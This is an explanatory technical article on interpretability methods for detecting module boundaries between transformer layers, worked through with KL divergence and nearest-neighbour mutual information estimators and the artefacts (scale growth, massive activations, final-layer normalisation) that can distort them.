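# Finding blocks of similar layers in neural networks with KL divergence and nearest-neighbour mutual information

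## Layers, activations and what a module boundary means

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models, processes text through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every piece of the text. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, record these numbers and compare them across layers. In some models, the layers seem to fall into runs of consecutive layers that resemble one another more than they resemble the rest of the network. Several studies call such a run a module, treat it as a stage of processing, and place a boundary where one run ends and the next begins.

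Module boundaries can help people study and modify networks. In *Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations*, Gao, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024) wanted to divide networks into smaller units that people could study one at a time. They trained a 12-layer version of BERT, an older language model, to tell positive Yelp reviews from negative ones, and a clustering algorithm put layers 1 to 8 in one group and layers 9 to 12 in another. They therefore suggested freezing the first eight layers and retraining only the rest for a new task. They also reported that a version with only four layers did about as well. A reliable boundary could also help someone choose which layers to prune (delete), which to edit to change a stored fact, or which to probe by training a small classifier on their activations to see what information it can recover.

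All of these uses assume that the boundary is a property of the network, not of the measurement method. Researchers most often name KL divergence and mutual information estimated from nearest neighbours as the information measures for finding boundaries, but both require choices that can move a boundary or produce one where the network has none.

### From tokens to hidden states

A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. An embedding table then turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of *d* numbers. The width *d* runs from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Much of the vocabulary below comes from that paper.

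The vector passes through *L* layers, each with two parts. The attention sublayer brings in information from other tokens. In a model that predicts the next token it draws only on the current position and earlier ones. The feed-forward sublayer, or MLP, works on each position separately, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the whole step in one line, here with simpler symbols:

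hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

The hidden state hₗ is the model's vector for one token after layer *l*. Within that layer, aₗ is the output of the attention sublayer and mₗ is the output of the feed-forward sublayer. After the last layer, a matrix converts the hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

The plus signs matter most for comparing layers, because they mean that a layer adds to its input instead of replacing it, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) states explicitly. The hidden state after any layer is therefore the embedding plus the outputs of all the sublayers so far. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) uses this decomposition to trace where a part of the state came from. Elhage and colleagues call the running sum the residual stream. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it.

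Consecutive hidden states therefore tend to look alike whether or not the network has modules. Lombardo and colleagues measured the updates in eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found them roughly perpendicular to the existing state at every depth. In an invented example, a hidden state starts with length 10, and each layer adds an update of length 2 that is perpendicular to the starting state and to all the other updates. After one layer, the cosine similarity between the new state and the starting state (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) is 10/√104, or about 0.98. It falls smoothly to 10/√140, or about 0.85, after ten layers, with no break at any layer.

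In real models, some layers update the residual stream more than others, and the pattern seems to depend on the model. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) cites earlier observations that the last layers often barely change the residual stream, which would make those layers look like a block. Lombardo and colleagues found nearly the opposite in the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families, where roughly the last fifth of the layers make strong updates confined to few directions.

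Although the updates are additive, a layer's state is a non-linear function of earlier states, because the two sublayer outputs depend non-linearly on the incoming state. Attention also depends on other tokens. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that adding a vector to the state at one layer changes every later update, so later states do not simply shift by that vector. A later layer can therefore depend heavily on an earlier one in ways that a simple correlation would miss, which is one argument for using mutual information.

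The running-sum description does not fit every network. It fits BERT only loosely, because BERT normalises the vector after each addition, which rescales everything accumulated so far. Some newer designs drop the fixed sum. In attention residuals, which *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) extends, each sublayer receives a learned mixture of earlier outputs. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a variant that first adds up the outputs of neighbouring sublayers into block summaries. Engineers choose these blocks in advance, so finding them in the activations would only recover a known design choice.

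### Two senses of "module"

In the layer-comparison studies, a module, or block, is a run of consecutive layers that score as more similar to each other than to layers outside the run. A boundary is the transition between two consecutive layers, such as 3→4. Many papers, including Gao and colleagues', also use "block" for a single layer with its attention and feed-forward parts. Below, that unit is always called a layer.

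Other researchers use "module" for a group of neurons, or individual hidden units, spread over many layers. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (AAAI 2026), Yu, Li and colleagues ran prompts through three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They recorded how strongly each neuron activated on each prompt, averaged over the prompt's tokens. Their algorithm sorts the neurons and prompts into *K* matched groups, which it scores by multiplying the average activation inside the matched groups by a term that penalises very small groups. It holds the prompt groups fixed and moves each neuron to the group where it most improves the score, then holds the neuron groups fixed and does the same for the prompts. It repeats these steps until no neuron or prompt changes group.

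The resulting modules span multiple layers. With five modules in the 3-billion-parameter model, the module Yu and colleagues labelled information retrieval drew mainly on lower layers, while the one for mathematics and code extended into deeper layers. To test whether the modules were meaningful, they trained a linear classifier to predict a prompt's category from the average activation of each module. With 15 modules in the largest model, the classifier was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 79.1% for modules from k-means, the best standard clustering method in that comparison.

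This modest gain shows that the modules carry information about the category, but not that the model relies on them. The separation between modules is also partly an assumption, because Yu and colleagues simplified the problem by requiring each neuron to belong to exactly one module, and set *K* themselves.

Evidence that a network's neurons form separate groups is not evidence that its layers form distinct blocks, or vice versa. Cleanly separated groups of neurons could each run evenly from the first layer to the last, with no boundary between layers. A network could also change sharply between two layers without having separable groups of neurons on either side.

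### From activations to named blocks

Studies that look for blocks of layers follow much the same procedure. One example is *Multi-Scale Manifold Alignment* (Zhang and Dong, 2025), which claims to find three blocks in each of several models.

1. Choose the texts. Zhang and Dong used 20,000, a third each from the Brown corpus of American English, Reuters news, and academic-style passages that GPT-2 had generated.
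2. Record the activations. The researcher runs each text through the trained model and stores the hidden state of every token after every layer. A 12-layer model gives 12 states per token, or 13 if the embedding counts as layer 0, so layer numbers in different papers can be off by one.
3. Pool or select tokens. A text of 300 tokens yields 300 vectors per layer. The researcher can average them, keep one (often the last), or treat every token as a separate sample. The last option gives far more samples, but tokens from the same text are not independent of each other.
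4. Reduce the dimensions. Hidden states have too many coordinates for most estimators, so researchers often apply principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the few directions in which the data vary most. Zhang and Dong kept 50.
5. Score each pair of layers. The score may be KL divergence, mutual information, or a geometric measure such as centered kernel alignment (CKA). Twelve layers make 66 distinct pairs, and the scores fill a layer-similarity matrix.
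6. Segment the matrix. A rule, or a person looking at a heatmap, picks the boundaries. Zhang and Dong's rule combines the change in mutual information at each transition with changes in attention span and in the accuracy of probes, and takes the two transitions with the highest combined score.
7. Name the blocks. Zhang and Dong called theirs local, intermediate and global, for processing at the level of words, sentences and whole documents.

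Early choices limit what later steps can detect. For example, averaging over tokens in step 3 discards the differences between words in the same text, so the scoring can miss a change in how layers handle individual words. Step 7 needs separate evidence because a matrix shows which layers resemble each other but not what they do.

### Reading a layer-similarity matrix

The matrix below is invented. It gives similarity scores from 0 to 1 for a network with six layers.

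| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The diagonal compares each layer with itself, so it carries no information. The entries next to it compare neighbouring layers and are 0.92, 0.93, 0.42, 0.94 and 0.92. The drop to 0.42 marks a boundary between layers 3 and 4. The rest of the matrix shows the same boundary, with one square of high values for layers 1 to 3, another for layers 4 to 6, and low values everywhere else. Similarity averages 0.91 for pairs within a block and 0.34 for pairs across the boundary. If the matrix holds distances instead of similarities, as with KL divergence, blocks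 appear as squares of low values.

High average similarity within blocks is not enough to establish a boundary. Suppose that in a second network similarity falls by 0.1 for each layer of separation, so that neighbours score 0.9 and layers two apart score 0.8. If we split this network at 3→4, pairs within each half average 0.87 and pairs across the split average 0.70, even though that transition is no different from the others. The averages differ because layers in the same half are closer together. The residual stream makes this kind of gradual decline likely, so a convincing boundary has to show a larger drop than the decline alone would produce.

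### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

All three quantities are easiest to understand with two outcomes. Suppose one coordinate of a hidden state is either high or low for each text.

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If the coordinate is high for half of the texts, its entropy is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, the maximum for two outcomes. If it is high for 90% of them, guessing "high" is usually right, and the entropy falls to 0.325 nats.

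KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If P is a 90/10 split from one layer and Q is an even split from another, then D(P‖Q) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.368 nats, while D(Q‖P) = 0.511 nats. Because KL divergence is not symmetric, researchers have to state which layer comes first or how they combined the two directions.

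Mutual information (MI) measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) ln [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Here p(x,y) is the probability that the two outcomes occur together. Suppose that in each of two layers the coordinate is high for half of the texts, and that the layers agree on 80% of texts, with both high for 40% and both low for 40%. The formula gives 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 = 0.193 nats. This is the amount by which knowing the outcome in the first layer reduces the uncertainty about the second, from 0.693 nats to 0.500.

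KL divergence compares two distributions without pairing their samples, so the two layers could have processed different texts. Mutual information needs paired samples, the states of the same text or token at both layers. Shuffling the texts of one layer in the last example leaves the KL divergence at zero, because each layer still has an even split, but reduces the mutual information from 0.193 nats to about zero.

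The two measures can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose the first layer is high for 90% of texts and the second is always the opposite. Each layer then completely determines the other, so the mutual information is 0.325 nats, the maximum for a 90/10 split. But the KL divergence is 1.76 nats, which suggests two very different layers. A matrix of KL scores and a matrix of MI scores from the same activations may therefore have boundaries in different places even if both are calculated correctly.

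Hidden states are vectors of continuous numbers, so integrals replace the sums and probability densities replace the probabilities. Nobody knows those densities for a trained network, so researchers have to estimate both measures from a finite set of samples.

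## KL divergence between layers

KL divergence compares probability distributions, but a transformer layer produces one fixed vector per token, so researchers first have to turn those vectors into distributions. Some methods pool a layer's states from many texts and treat them as samples from a distribution, while others convert each state into a list of probabilities. This choice can greatly change the KL divergence computed from the same activations.

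### Fitting a Gaussian to each layer

The simplest approach treats the states of a layer as draws from a Gaussian, the bell-shaped distribution extended to *d* dimensions. The researcher needs only each layer's mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how pairs of coordinates vary together. If P has mean μ₁ and covariance Σ₁, and Q has μ₂ and Σ₂, the KL divergence has a closed form:

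D(P‖Q) = ½ [ tr(Σ₂⁻¹Σ₁) + (μ₂ − μ₁)ᵀ Σ₂⁻¹ (μ₂ − μ₁) − d + ln(det Σ₂ / det Σ₁) ]

The trace term compares the spread of the two layers' states, and the next term measures the gap between their means in units of Q's spread. The determinants compare the volumes that the two sets of states fill.

Problems with the method tend to come from Σ₂⁻¹, the inverse of Q's covariance. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 coordinates, so its covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries, and a matrix estimated from fewer than 769 states has no inverse. Even with plenty of data, directions in which a layer barely varies can dominate the result. If P has a variance of 0.1 in some direction and Q has 0.001, that direction alone adds 47 nats. Researchers often add a small constant to every variance to keep the matrix invertible, but adding 0.01 here cuts the contribution to 3.3 nats.

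Hidden states are also often far from Gaussian. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) plotted the highest-variance coordinate at every layer of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. Many of the plots have two peaks, one of which comes from a particular kind of token, such as full stops or the first token of the text. A Gaussian fit cannot represent two peaks, so it gives a KL of zero between a two-peaked layer and a bell-shaped one whenever their means and covariances match.

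### Histograms and softmax

A histogram can estimate KL divergence without assuming that the distribution has a particular shape. The researcher divides the range of a coordinate into bins, counts the states in each bin, and puts the proportions into the discrete KL formula. A joint histogram of all the coordinates is impractical, because ten bins for each of 50 coordinates would make 10⁵⁰ bins. Researchers usually make one histogram per coordinate instead and average the KL values, which ignores all relationships between coordinates.

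Empty bins are the main problem. If a bin holds 1% of P's states and none of Q's, the formula divides by zero and the KL is infinite. This can happen at any sample size, so simple counting has infinite bias and variance (Zhao and Lai, 2020, *Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions*). Zhao and Lai add that binning works especially badly for heavy-tailed data, because few samples land in the outer bins. Adding a small constant to each count keeps the KL finite, but the result then depends on the constant. With 1,000 states per layer, the bin that is empty in Q contributes about 0.023 nats if the constant is 1 and 0.092 if it is 0.001.

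Softmax works on one state at a time. It turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ)

The researcher applies softmax to a token's hidden states at two layers, computes the KL divergence between the results, and averages over tokens. But the coordinates of a hidden state are not competing outcomes, so these "probabilities" have no natural meaning. The exponential also lets the largest coordinate dominate. If one coordinate is 10 and the other 767 are 0, the first receives 97% of the probability.

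*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used squares instead of exponentials, with pᵢ = hᵢ² / Σⱼ hⱼ², to compare a token's state with the model's normalisation weights rather than one layer with another. This removes the effect of the state's overall scale, but it also discards signs, so a state and its exact opposite have a KL divergence of zero.

### Density ratios from nearest neighbours

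D(P‖Q) is the average of ln [p(x)/q(x)] over states x drawn from P, so we can estimate it by estimating the ratio of the two densities at those states. Wang, Kulkarni and Verdú published a kNN estimator that does this in *Divergence estimation for multidimensional densities via κ-nearest-neighbor distances* (2009). It uses *n* states from P and *m* from Q.

1. Take a state xᵢ from P and find the distance εᵢ to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other states from P. A ball of radius εᵢ holds k of the other n − 1 states, so the density of P there is roughly k/(n − 1) divided by the volume of the ball.
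2. Find the distance νᵢ from the same xᵢ to its k-th nearest neighbour among the states from Q. The density of Q there is roughly k/m divided by the volume of a ball of radius νᵢ.
3. Divide the two densities. The volume of a ball grows as its radius to the power *d*, so k and the geometric constants cancel, leaving [m/(n − 1)] (νᵢ/εᵢ)ᵈ.
4. Take the logarithm and average over all the states from P.

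The result is:

D̂(P‖Q) = (d/n) Σ ln(νᵢ/εᵢ) + ln [m/(n − 1)]

If states from P are usually closer to each other than to states from Q, the ratios exceed 1 and the estimate is high.

The method needs no bins and doesn't assume a shape for the distributions, and k can stay fixed as the sample grows. Pérez-Cruz (2008), in *Estimation of Information Theoretic Measures for Continuous Random Variables*, proved that the KL estimate then converges even though the density estimates do not. Noise in the density estimates shifts the logarithms of both densities by the same average amount, so the shifts cancel. They don't cancel if only one density is estimated from neighbours, for example when a researcher compares a layer with a known distribution. According to *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026), fixed-k estimates of that kind stay biased, but letting k grow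 at a suitable rate with the sample removes the bias.

High dimensions are a more serious difficulty. The formula multiplies the average log ratio by *d*, so in 50 dimensions a 10% error in every distance ratio shifts the estimate by almost 5 nats. *A New Estimator of Kullback–Leibler Divergence via Shannon Entropy* (2026) recommends nearest-neighbour methods chiefly for data of moderate dimension. For smooth distributions with Gaussian-like tails, Zhao and Lai bound the bias by a term that shrinks as n^(−2/(d+2)), apart from a logarithmic factor, where n is the size of the smaller sample. Halving that term takes four times as many samples in two dimensions and 2²⁶, or about 67 million, times as many in 50. This is a worst-case bound, and real activations may behave better. But Zhao and Lai also proved that no other estimator can do much better across the same class of distributions.

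Activations also violate the proofs' requirement of independent samples from the two distributions, because researchers usually record the same tokens at both layers. *Irreversibility and symmetry breaking in the creation and annihilation of defects* (2025), a physics paper that uses the estimator, states this requirement explicitly. Because the residual stream carries each state forward, a state's nearest neighbour in the next layer may be its own updated copy. Suppose k is 1 and the update moves a state half as far as the distance to its nearest neighbour in its own layer. In 50 dimensions, that state contributes −35 nats or less, although a true KL divergence cannot be negative. Using different texts for the two layers avoids this problem.

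Exact duplicates also make the estimate fail. In a model where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, a start-of-text marker at the front of every text always has the same hidden state. The distance εᵢ between two copies is zero, so the estimate is infinite unless the researcher removes the duplicates.

### Next-token probabilities and the logit lens

The logit lens reads a hidden state as a prediction. To produce its output, a model normalises the state from the last layer, multiplies it by the unembedding matrix *W* to get one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary, and applies softmax. The logit lens applies the same steps to the hidden state of an earlier layer:

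pₗ = softmax(W · norm(hₗ))

The distributions pₗ and pₘ give probabilities for real outcomes, the possible next tokens. The researcher computes D(pₗ‖pₘ) for each token in the text and averages the results. This average measures how much the decoder's predictions from layer *l* differ from its predictions from layer *m*.

The method's main weakness is its decoder, because training fits *W* to the last layer. *W* may therefore decode an early layer poorly if that layer holds the same information in different directions, and this can produce a large KL even when the information hasn't changed. The tuned lens, a variant of the method, reduces this problem by training a separate linear map to apply to each layer before decoding. A small KL doesn't show that two layers hold the same information either, because they can give the same next-token prediction while holding different information about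 the rest of the text.

The size of a jump between layers also depends on the comparison point. In GPT-2, the lens shows an abrupt change near the first layers in each layer's KL divergence from the final prediction. The divergence from the input also jumps there, but by less.

### Rescaling and shuffling

Suppose the states at layer A follow a standard Gaussian in 50 dimensions, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate, and layer B doubles every state. Layer B has neither gained nor lost information, since halving its states recovers layer A exactly. But its variance is now 4, and the Gaussian formula gives:

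D(B‖A) = ½ [50 × 4 − 50 − 50 ln 4] = 40.3 nats

D(A‖B) = ½ [50 / 4 − 50 + 50 ln 4] = 15.9 nats

These are the true values for the two distributions, so a better estimator would not remove them. They also grow with the number of dimensions. The same doubling across all 768 coordinates of GPT-2 would give 620 and 244 nats.

Conversely, the KL divergence can be zero when two layers share no information, as with the shuffled two-outcome coordinates. Suppose layers A and B both follow the standard Gaussian, and each coordinate of a text's state at A has a correlation of 0.9 with the same coordinate at B. The mutual information between the layers is 41.5 nats, and the KL divergence is zero. Shuffling the states at B among the texts reduces the mutual information to zero but leaves the KL divergence unchanged.

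Gaussian fits, histograms and the nearest-neighbour estimator pool each layer's states, so their KL values stay the same when one layer's states are shuffled among tokens. Softmax and the logit lens compare states of the same token, so shuffling would normally raise their KL values.

KL divergence also depends on the coordinate system. Applying the same reversible transformation to both layers leaves it unchanged, but transforming only one layer can change it, as the doubling does and as a rotation can. For example, if two coordinates have variances of 4 and 1 at one layer and a quarter turn swaps the variances at the next, the KL divergence is 1.1 nats, even though reversing the turn recovers the original states exactly.

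There is some reason to compare raw coordinates across the layers of a transformer, because every layer adds to the same residual stream. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) found that individual coordinates of the stream are strongly continuous from layer to layer. Running PCA separately on each layer loses this shared coordinate system, because the first component at one layer may not match the first component at the next.

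### Direction and symmetrised versions

D(P‖Q) is large when P has many states in a region where Q has almost none. In the doubling example, most of layer B's states lie further out than layer A's usually do, so D(B‖A) is larger than D(A‖B). A layer-similarity matrix that uses only one direction can therefore show a stronger boundary than a matrix that uses the other.

The simplest way to make the matrix symmetric is to add the KL divergences in the two directions, which *A class of Rényi information estimators for multidimensional densities* (2008) shows how to do with nearest neighbours. The sum is 56.25 nats for the doubling example. However, a single huge value in either direction still dominates the sum.

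Jensen-Shannon divergence also puts a limit on the values. It compares each distribution with M, an equal mixture of the two:

JS(P,Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

M is positive wherever P or Q is, so the result is always finite. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to ln 2 (0.693 nats) for distributions that do not overlap. The result still depends on scale. In the doubling example it is about 0.69 nats, close to the maximum, because Gaussians of different widths hardly overlap in 50 dimensions. A matrix of these values may therefore make nearly every pair of layers look completely different.

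Another bounded and symmetric measure is the Bhattacharyya coefficient, the integral of √(p(x)q(x)), which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that don't overlap. Murphy (2026), in *Tracing Distinguishability Through Transformer Processing with Stochastic LayerNorm*, used it to compare hidden states in GPT-2 small. He added noise wherever the model reads from its residual stream and retrained it to match the original's predictions. The noise turned each hidden state into a distribution, and he measured how much the distributions for two inputs overlapped at the same point in the network. This overlap is tied to the model's function because states that overlap must lead to outputs that overlap.

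Murphy's measure compares inputs, not layers, so it does not produce a layer-similarity matrix. His training procedure divided a fixed amount of precision among the points where the model reads the stream, and the split was fairly even across depth except at the first and last layers. This shows no sign of sharp internal stages, but a network could change what it represents without changing how precisely it reads the stream.

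### Growth of the residual stream

If scale changes KL, an increase in the norm (length) of hidden states can look like a change in processing. According to *Residual stream norms grow exponentially*, an Alignment Forum post, the norm of hidden states in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41. Over those 36 layers, the states become almost five times as long. In the smallest GPT-2, the norm grows even faster, and its growth rate rises with depth. In some models from the research group EleutherAI, however, norms fall with depth. The nearly perpendicular updates that Lombardo and colleagues measured in more recent models would also lengthen the state.

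This growth alone can produce a large KL between distant layers. If each layer of GPT-2 XL only rescaled a 50-dimensional Gaussian by a factor of 1.045, the KL from a layer to the one before it would be 0.10 nats, and the KL from layer 41 to layer 5 would be about 490 nats.

Uneven growth creates jumps in KL between neighbouring layers, while steady growth by itself only makes KL rise smoothly with distance. For small changes, KL rises with roughly the square of the growth rate, so a layer that lengthens states by 9% produces about four times the KL of one that lengthens them by 4.5%.

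Zhang and Dong reported that KL divergence in GPT-2 jumps from 9.1 to 19.6 at the 2→3 transition and from 6.7 to 17.9 at 8→9, but they didn't state the direction of the KL divergence. In the 50-dimensional example, rescaling by 1.45 gives 9.0 nats and rescaling by 1.68 gives 19.6, so a modest difference in how much the activations grow between layers could produce a jump of the reported size. Whether it did depends on how Zhang and Dong scaled the activations and estimated the KL divergence.

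Such growth may have little effect on the next layer. In GPT-2, every sublayer normalises the hidden state before using it, so doubling the state leaves the sublayer's input almost unchanged. The growth does, however, make later updates smaller relative to the state. The Alignment Forum post suggests that models may benefit from this growth, because normalisation makes it hard for a layer to cancel old information exactly but easy to overshadow it with larger updates.

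### Massive activations

In many models, a few coordinates of a few tokens take values, called massive activations, that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that they usually occur on the first token of a text, and in some models on delimiters such as full stops, always in the same few coordinates.

They can also appear within a single layer. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) traces them in LLaMA2-7B, a 32-layer model, using 100 sequences. They first appear at layer 2, stay almost constant until layer 30, and then shrink. If a KL matrix includes these tokens, a few coordinates could split the model into a short early block, a long middle block and a short late block.

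Newer models show the same abrupt onset. In Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues found it at layer 7, where the feed-forward sublayer and the normalisation just before it together amplify the first token. In later layers, that token's state stays almost the same, and it also varies little between inputs. They found a similar layer in models of other sizes and families.

The residual stream seems to explain why massive activations persist across layers. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that in networks without residual connections, they still emerged in early layers but mostly did not persist into later ones.

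An invented example shows how strongly a small fraction of tokens can affect KL. At layer A, a coordinate follows a standard Gaussian. At layer B, it is unchanged for 99% of tokens but moves to around 1,000 for the other 1%. The table gives the exact divergences and those computed from a Gaussian fit.

| | Exact | Gaussian fit |
|---|---|---|
| D(B‖A) | about 5,000 nats | about 5,000 nats |
| D(A‖B) | 0.010 nats | 4.1 nats |

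Changing 1% of tokens produces an enormous KL divergence in one direction. The true divergence in the other direction is negligible, but the Gaussian fit overstates it about 400-fold because it uses a single wide bell curve to cover both the changed and unchanged tokens. Jensen-Shannon divergence works well here because its exact value, 0.0035 nats, reflects how few tokens changed.

The nearest-neighbour estimator is less sensitive to the affected tokens because it takes the logarithm of distances, but they can still raise the estimate. If these tokens at layer B are 1,000 times closer to each other than to anything at layer A, each contributes 345 nats in 50 dimensions. If they make up 1% of all tokens, they add 3.5 nats to the average.

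Averaging over tokens does not remove the effect either. A value of 1,000 on the first token adds 5 to the average of a 200-token text and 3.3 to that of a 300-token text. The averaged coordinate therefore depends partly on text length, starting at the layer where the massive activation appears.

Timkey and van Schijndel measured how strongly a few coordinates dominate each of GPT-2's 12 layers. Using 85,000 tokens from Wikipedia, they calculated Euclidean distances and cosine similarities between random pairs of tokens, with and without the layer's three most dominant coordinates. For distance, these were the coordinates with the highest variance; for cosine similarity, they were the ones that contributed most to the average similarity. The table shows how much of the variation in the original distances and similarities the remaining 765 coordinates could explain. A low value means that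 three coordinates largely determined which tokens looked similar.

| Layer | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (embedding) | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| 1 | 0.975 | 0.888 |
| 2 | 0.783 | 0.899 |
| 3 | 0.257 | 0.849 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.775 |
| 5 | 0.159 | 0.719 |
| 6 | 0.090 | 0.684 |
| 7 | 0.037 | 0.713 |
| 8 | 0.007 | 0.797 |
| 9 | 0.002 | 0.490 |
| 10 | 0.022 | 0.428 |
| 11 | 0.974 | 0.352 |
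| 12 | 0.333 | 0.232 |

The Euclidean value drops from 0.783 to 0.257 at 2→3, and the cosine value has its largest drop, from 0.797 to 0.490, at 8→9. These are the two transitions where Zhang and Dong reported jumps in KL. The match is suggestive but weak, because only one of the two transitions stands out in each column, and the largest Euclidean change is at 10→11, where they placed no boundary. The comparison also assumes that they used the 12-layer GPT-2, as their layer numbers suggest. Recomputing their KL matrix without the dominant coordinates would be a more direct test.

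In XLNet, a single coordinate produces a jump in the average cosine similarity between random tokens, from 0.177 at layer 5 to 0.514 at layer 6. That coordinate accounts for 70% of the first figure and 91% of the second, while all the others together contribute about 0.05 at both layers.

Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardisation, which subtracts each coordinate's mean at a given layer and divides by its standard deviation. Earlier work had suggested that word representations become much worse in the final layers, because their similarities matched human ratings less closely. The apparent decline disappeared after standardisation. Standardisation would also reduce the KL in the doubling example to zero, but it removes real differences in mean and variance along with spurious ones, and it does not undo a rotation.

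The dominant coordinates seem to affect the model's predictions, but not in proportion to their effect on similarity scores. Timkey and van Schijndel set individual coordinates to zero and measured the KL divergence between the model's original and altered next-token predictions. The coordinates that dominated cosine similarity did not dominate this KL divergence. However, Conjecture's *Basic facts about language model internals* reports that zeroing the outlier coordinates in GPT-2 small raises its prediction error disproportionately.

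### The last stored hidden state

A jump in KL divergence between the last two layers can come from how the software records hidden states. GPT-2 normalises the residual stream after its final layer, just before the unembedding matrix. In the Hugging Face Transformers library, which many researchers use to extract activations, the last entry in GPT-2's list of hidden states is taken after this normalisation. All the earlier entries come straight from the residual stream. Comparing the last two entries therefore measures both the effect of the final layer and a change of scale.

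The change can be large. Before any learned rescaling, this normalisation gives every state a length of √d, about 27.7 in GPT-2 small. If it shrinks a 50-dimensional Gaussian tenfold, the KL from the unnormalised states to the normalised ones is about 2,360 nats, and the KL in the other direction is about 90. The KL across this transition can even be infinite because, as Murphy notes, layer normalisation places every state on the surface of a sphere, whereas the states before it can spread through the full space. An estimator will still return a finite number, but that number will depend on the estimator's settings.

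In Timkey and van Schijndel's data, average cosine similarity rises from 0.640 to 0.885 between layers 11 and 12 of GPT-2, and the share of it that comes from the largest coordinate rises from 28% to 76%. They loaded their models from Hugging Face and do not discuss the final normalisation, so some of this change may come from how the library handles that step.

The logit lens can have the reverse problem. Code that normalises every stored state before decoding will normalise the last one twice, which makes the final prediction wrong, along with every KL divergence measured against it.

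This artefact could create a boundary at 11→12 in GPT-2, but not at 2→3 or 8→9. It is also the easiest of these problems to avoid, by recording the last layer's output before the final normalisation is applied.

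## Mutual information between layers and the nearest-neighbour estimator

Mutual information (MI) avoids the scale problems of KL divergence because it doesn't change when every state at one layer is doubled or rotated. But a trained transformer normally computes each layer deterministically from the previous one, so the true MI between full layers is either infinite or the same for almost every pair. Most of the contrast in an MI matrix must therefore come from how the researcher prepares the states and estimates the MI.

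### Why the true matrix is infinite or flat

For two Gaussian variables with correlation r, the mutual information (MI) is −½ ln(1 − r²). It is 0.83 nats at r = 0.9, 1.96 at 0.99 and 6.56 at 0.999999, and it grows without limit as r approaches 1. If one continuous variable exactly determines another, the MI is infinite, because knowing the first to unlimited precision gives the second just as precisely. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg et al., 2018) points out that the true MI between a continuous input and a hidden layer is therefore infinite in ordinary networks with smooth activation functions.

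Text is discrete, so a finite calculation fits transformers better. Suppose *N* different texts are run through a model, and every layer gives each text a different state. The state at any layer then identifies the text, which determines the state at every other layer. The MI between any two layers therefore equals the entropy of the texts, which is ln *N* if all are equally likely. With 20,000 equally likely texts, all 66 pairs of layers in a 12-layer model have an MI of about 9.9 nats, so the MI matrix has no block boundaries.

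This argument requires that no two texts share a state. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that this holds with probability one for the last token's state in models where tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs.

1. The squared distance between the states of two texts is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's parameters. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameter settings with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper.
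2. For any two texts, some parameter setting gives them different states. The distance is therefore not zero everywhere.
3. Random initialisation has zero probability of landing exactly on a set with no volume. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend the distribution of possible parameters, but it cannot squash that distribution onto such a set.

The proof fails if someone builds a collision deliberately, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. It also does not cover BERT, where tokens attend in both directions.

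Nikolaou and colleagues then looked for collisions in trained models. They compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two states within 10⁻⁶ of each other at any layer. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the states of all its tokens at one layer by trying candidate tokens in turn until the state matches. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 small without error.

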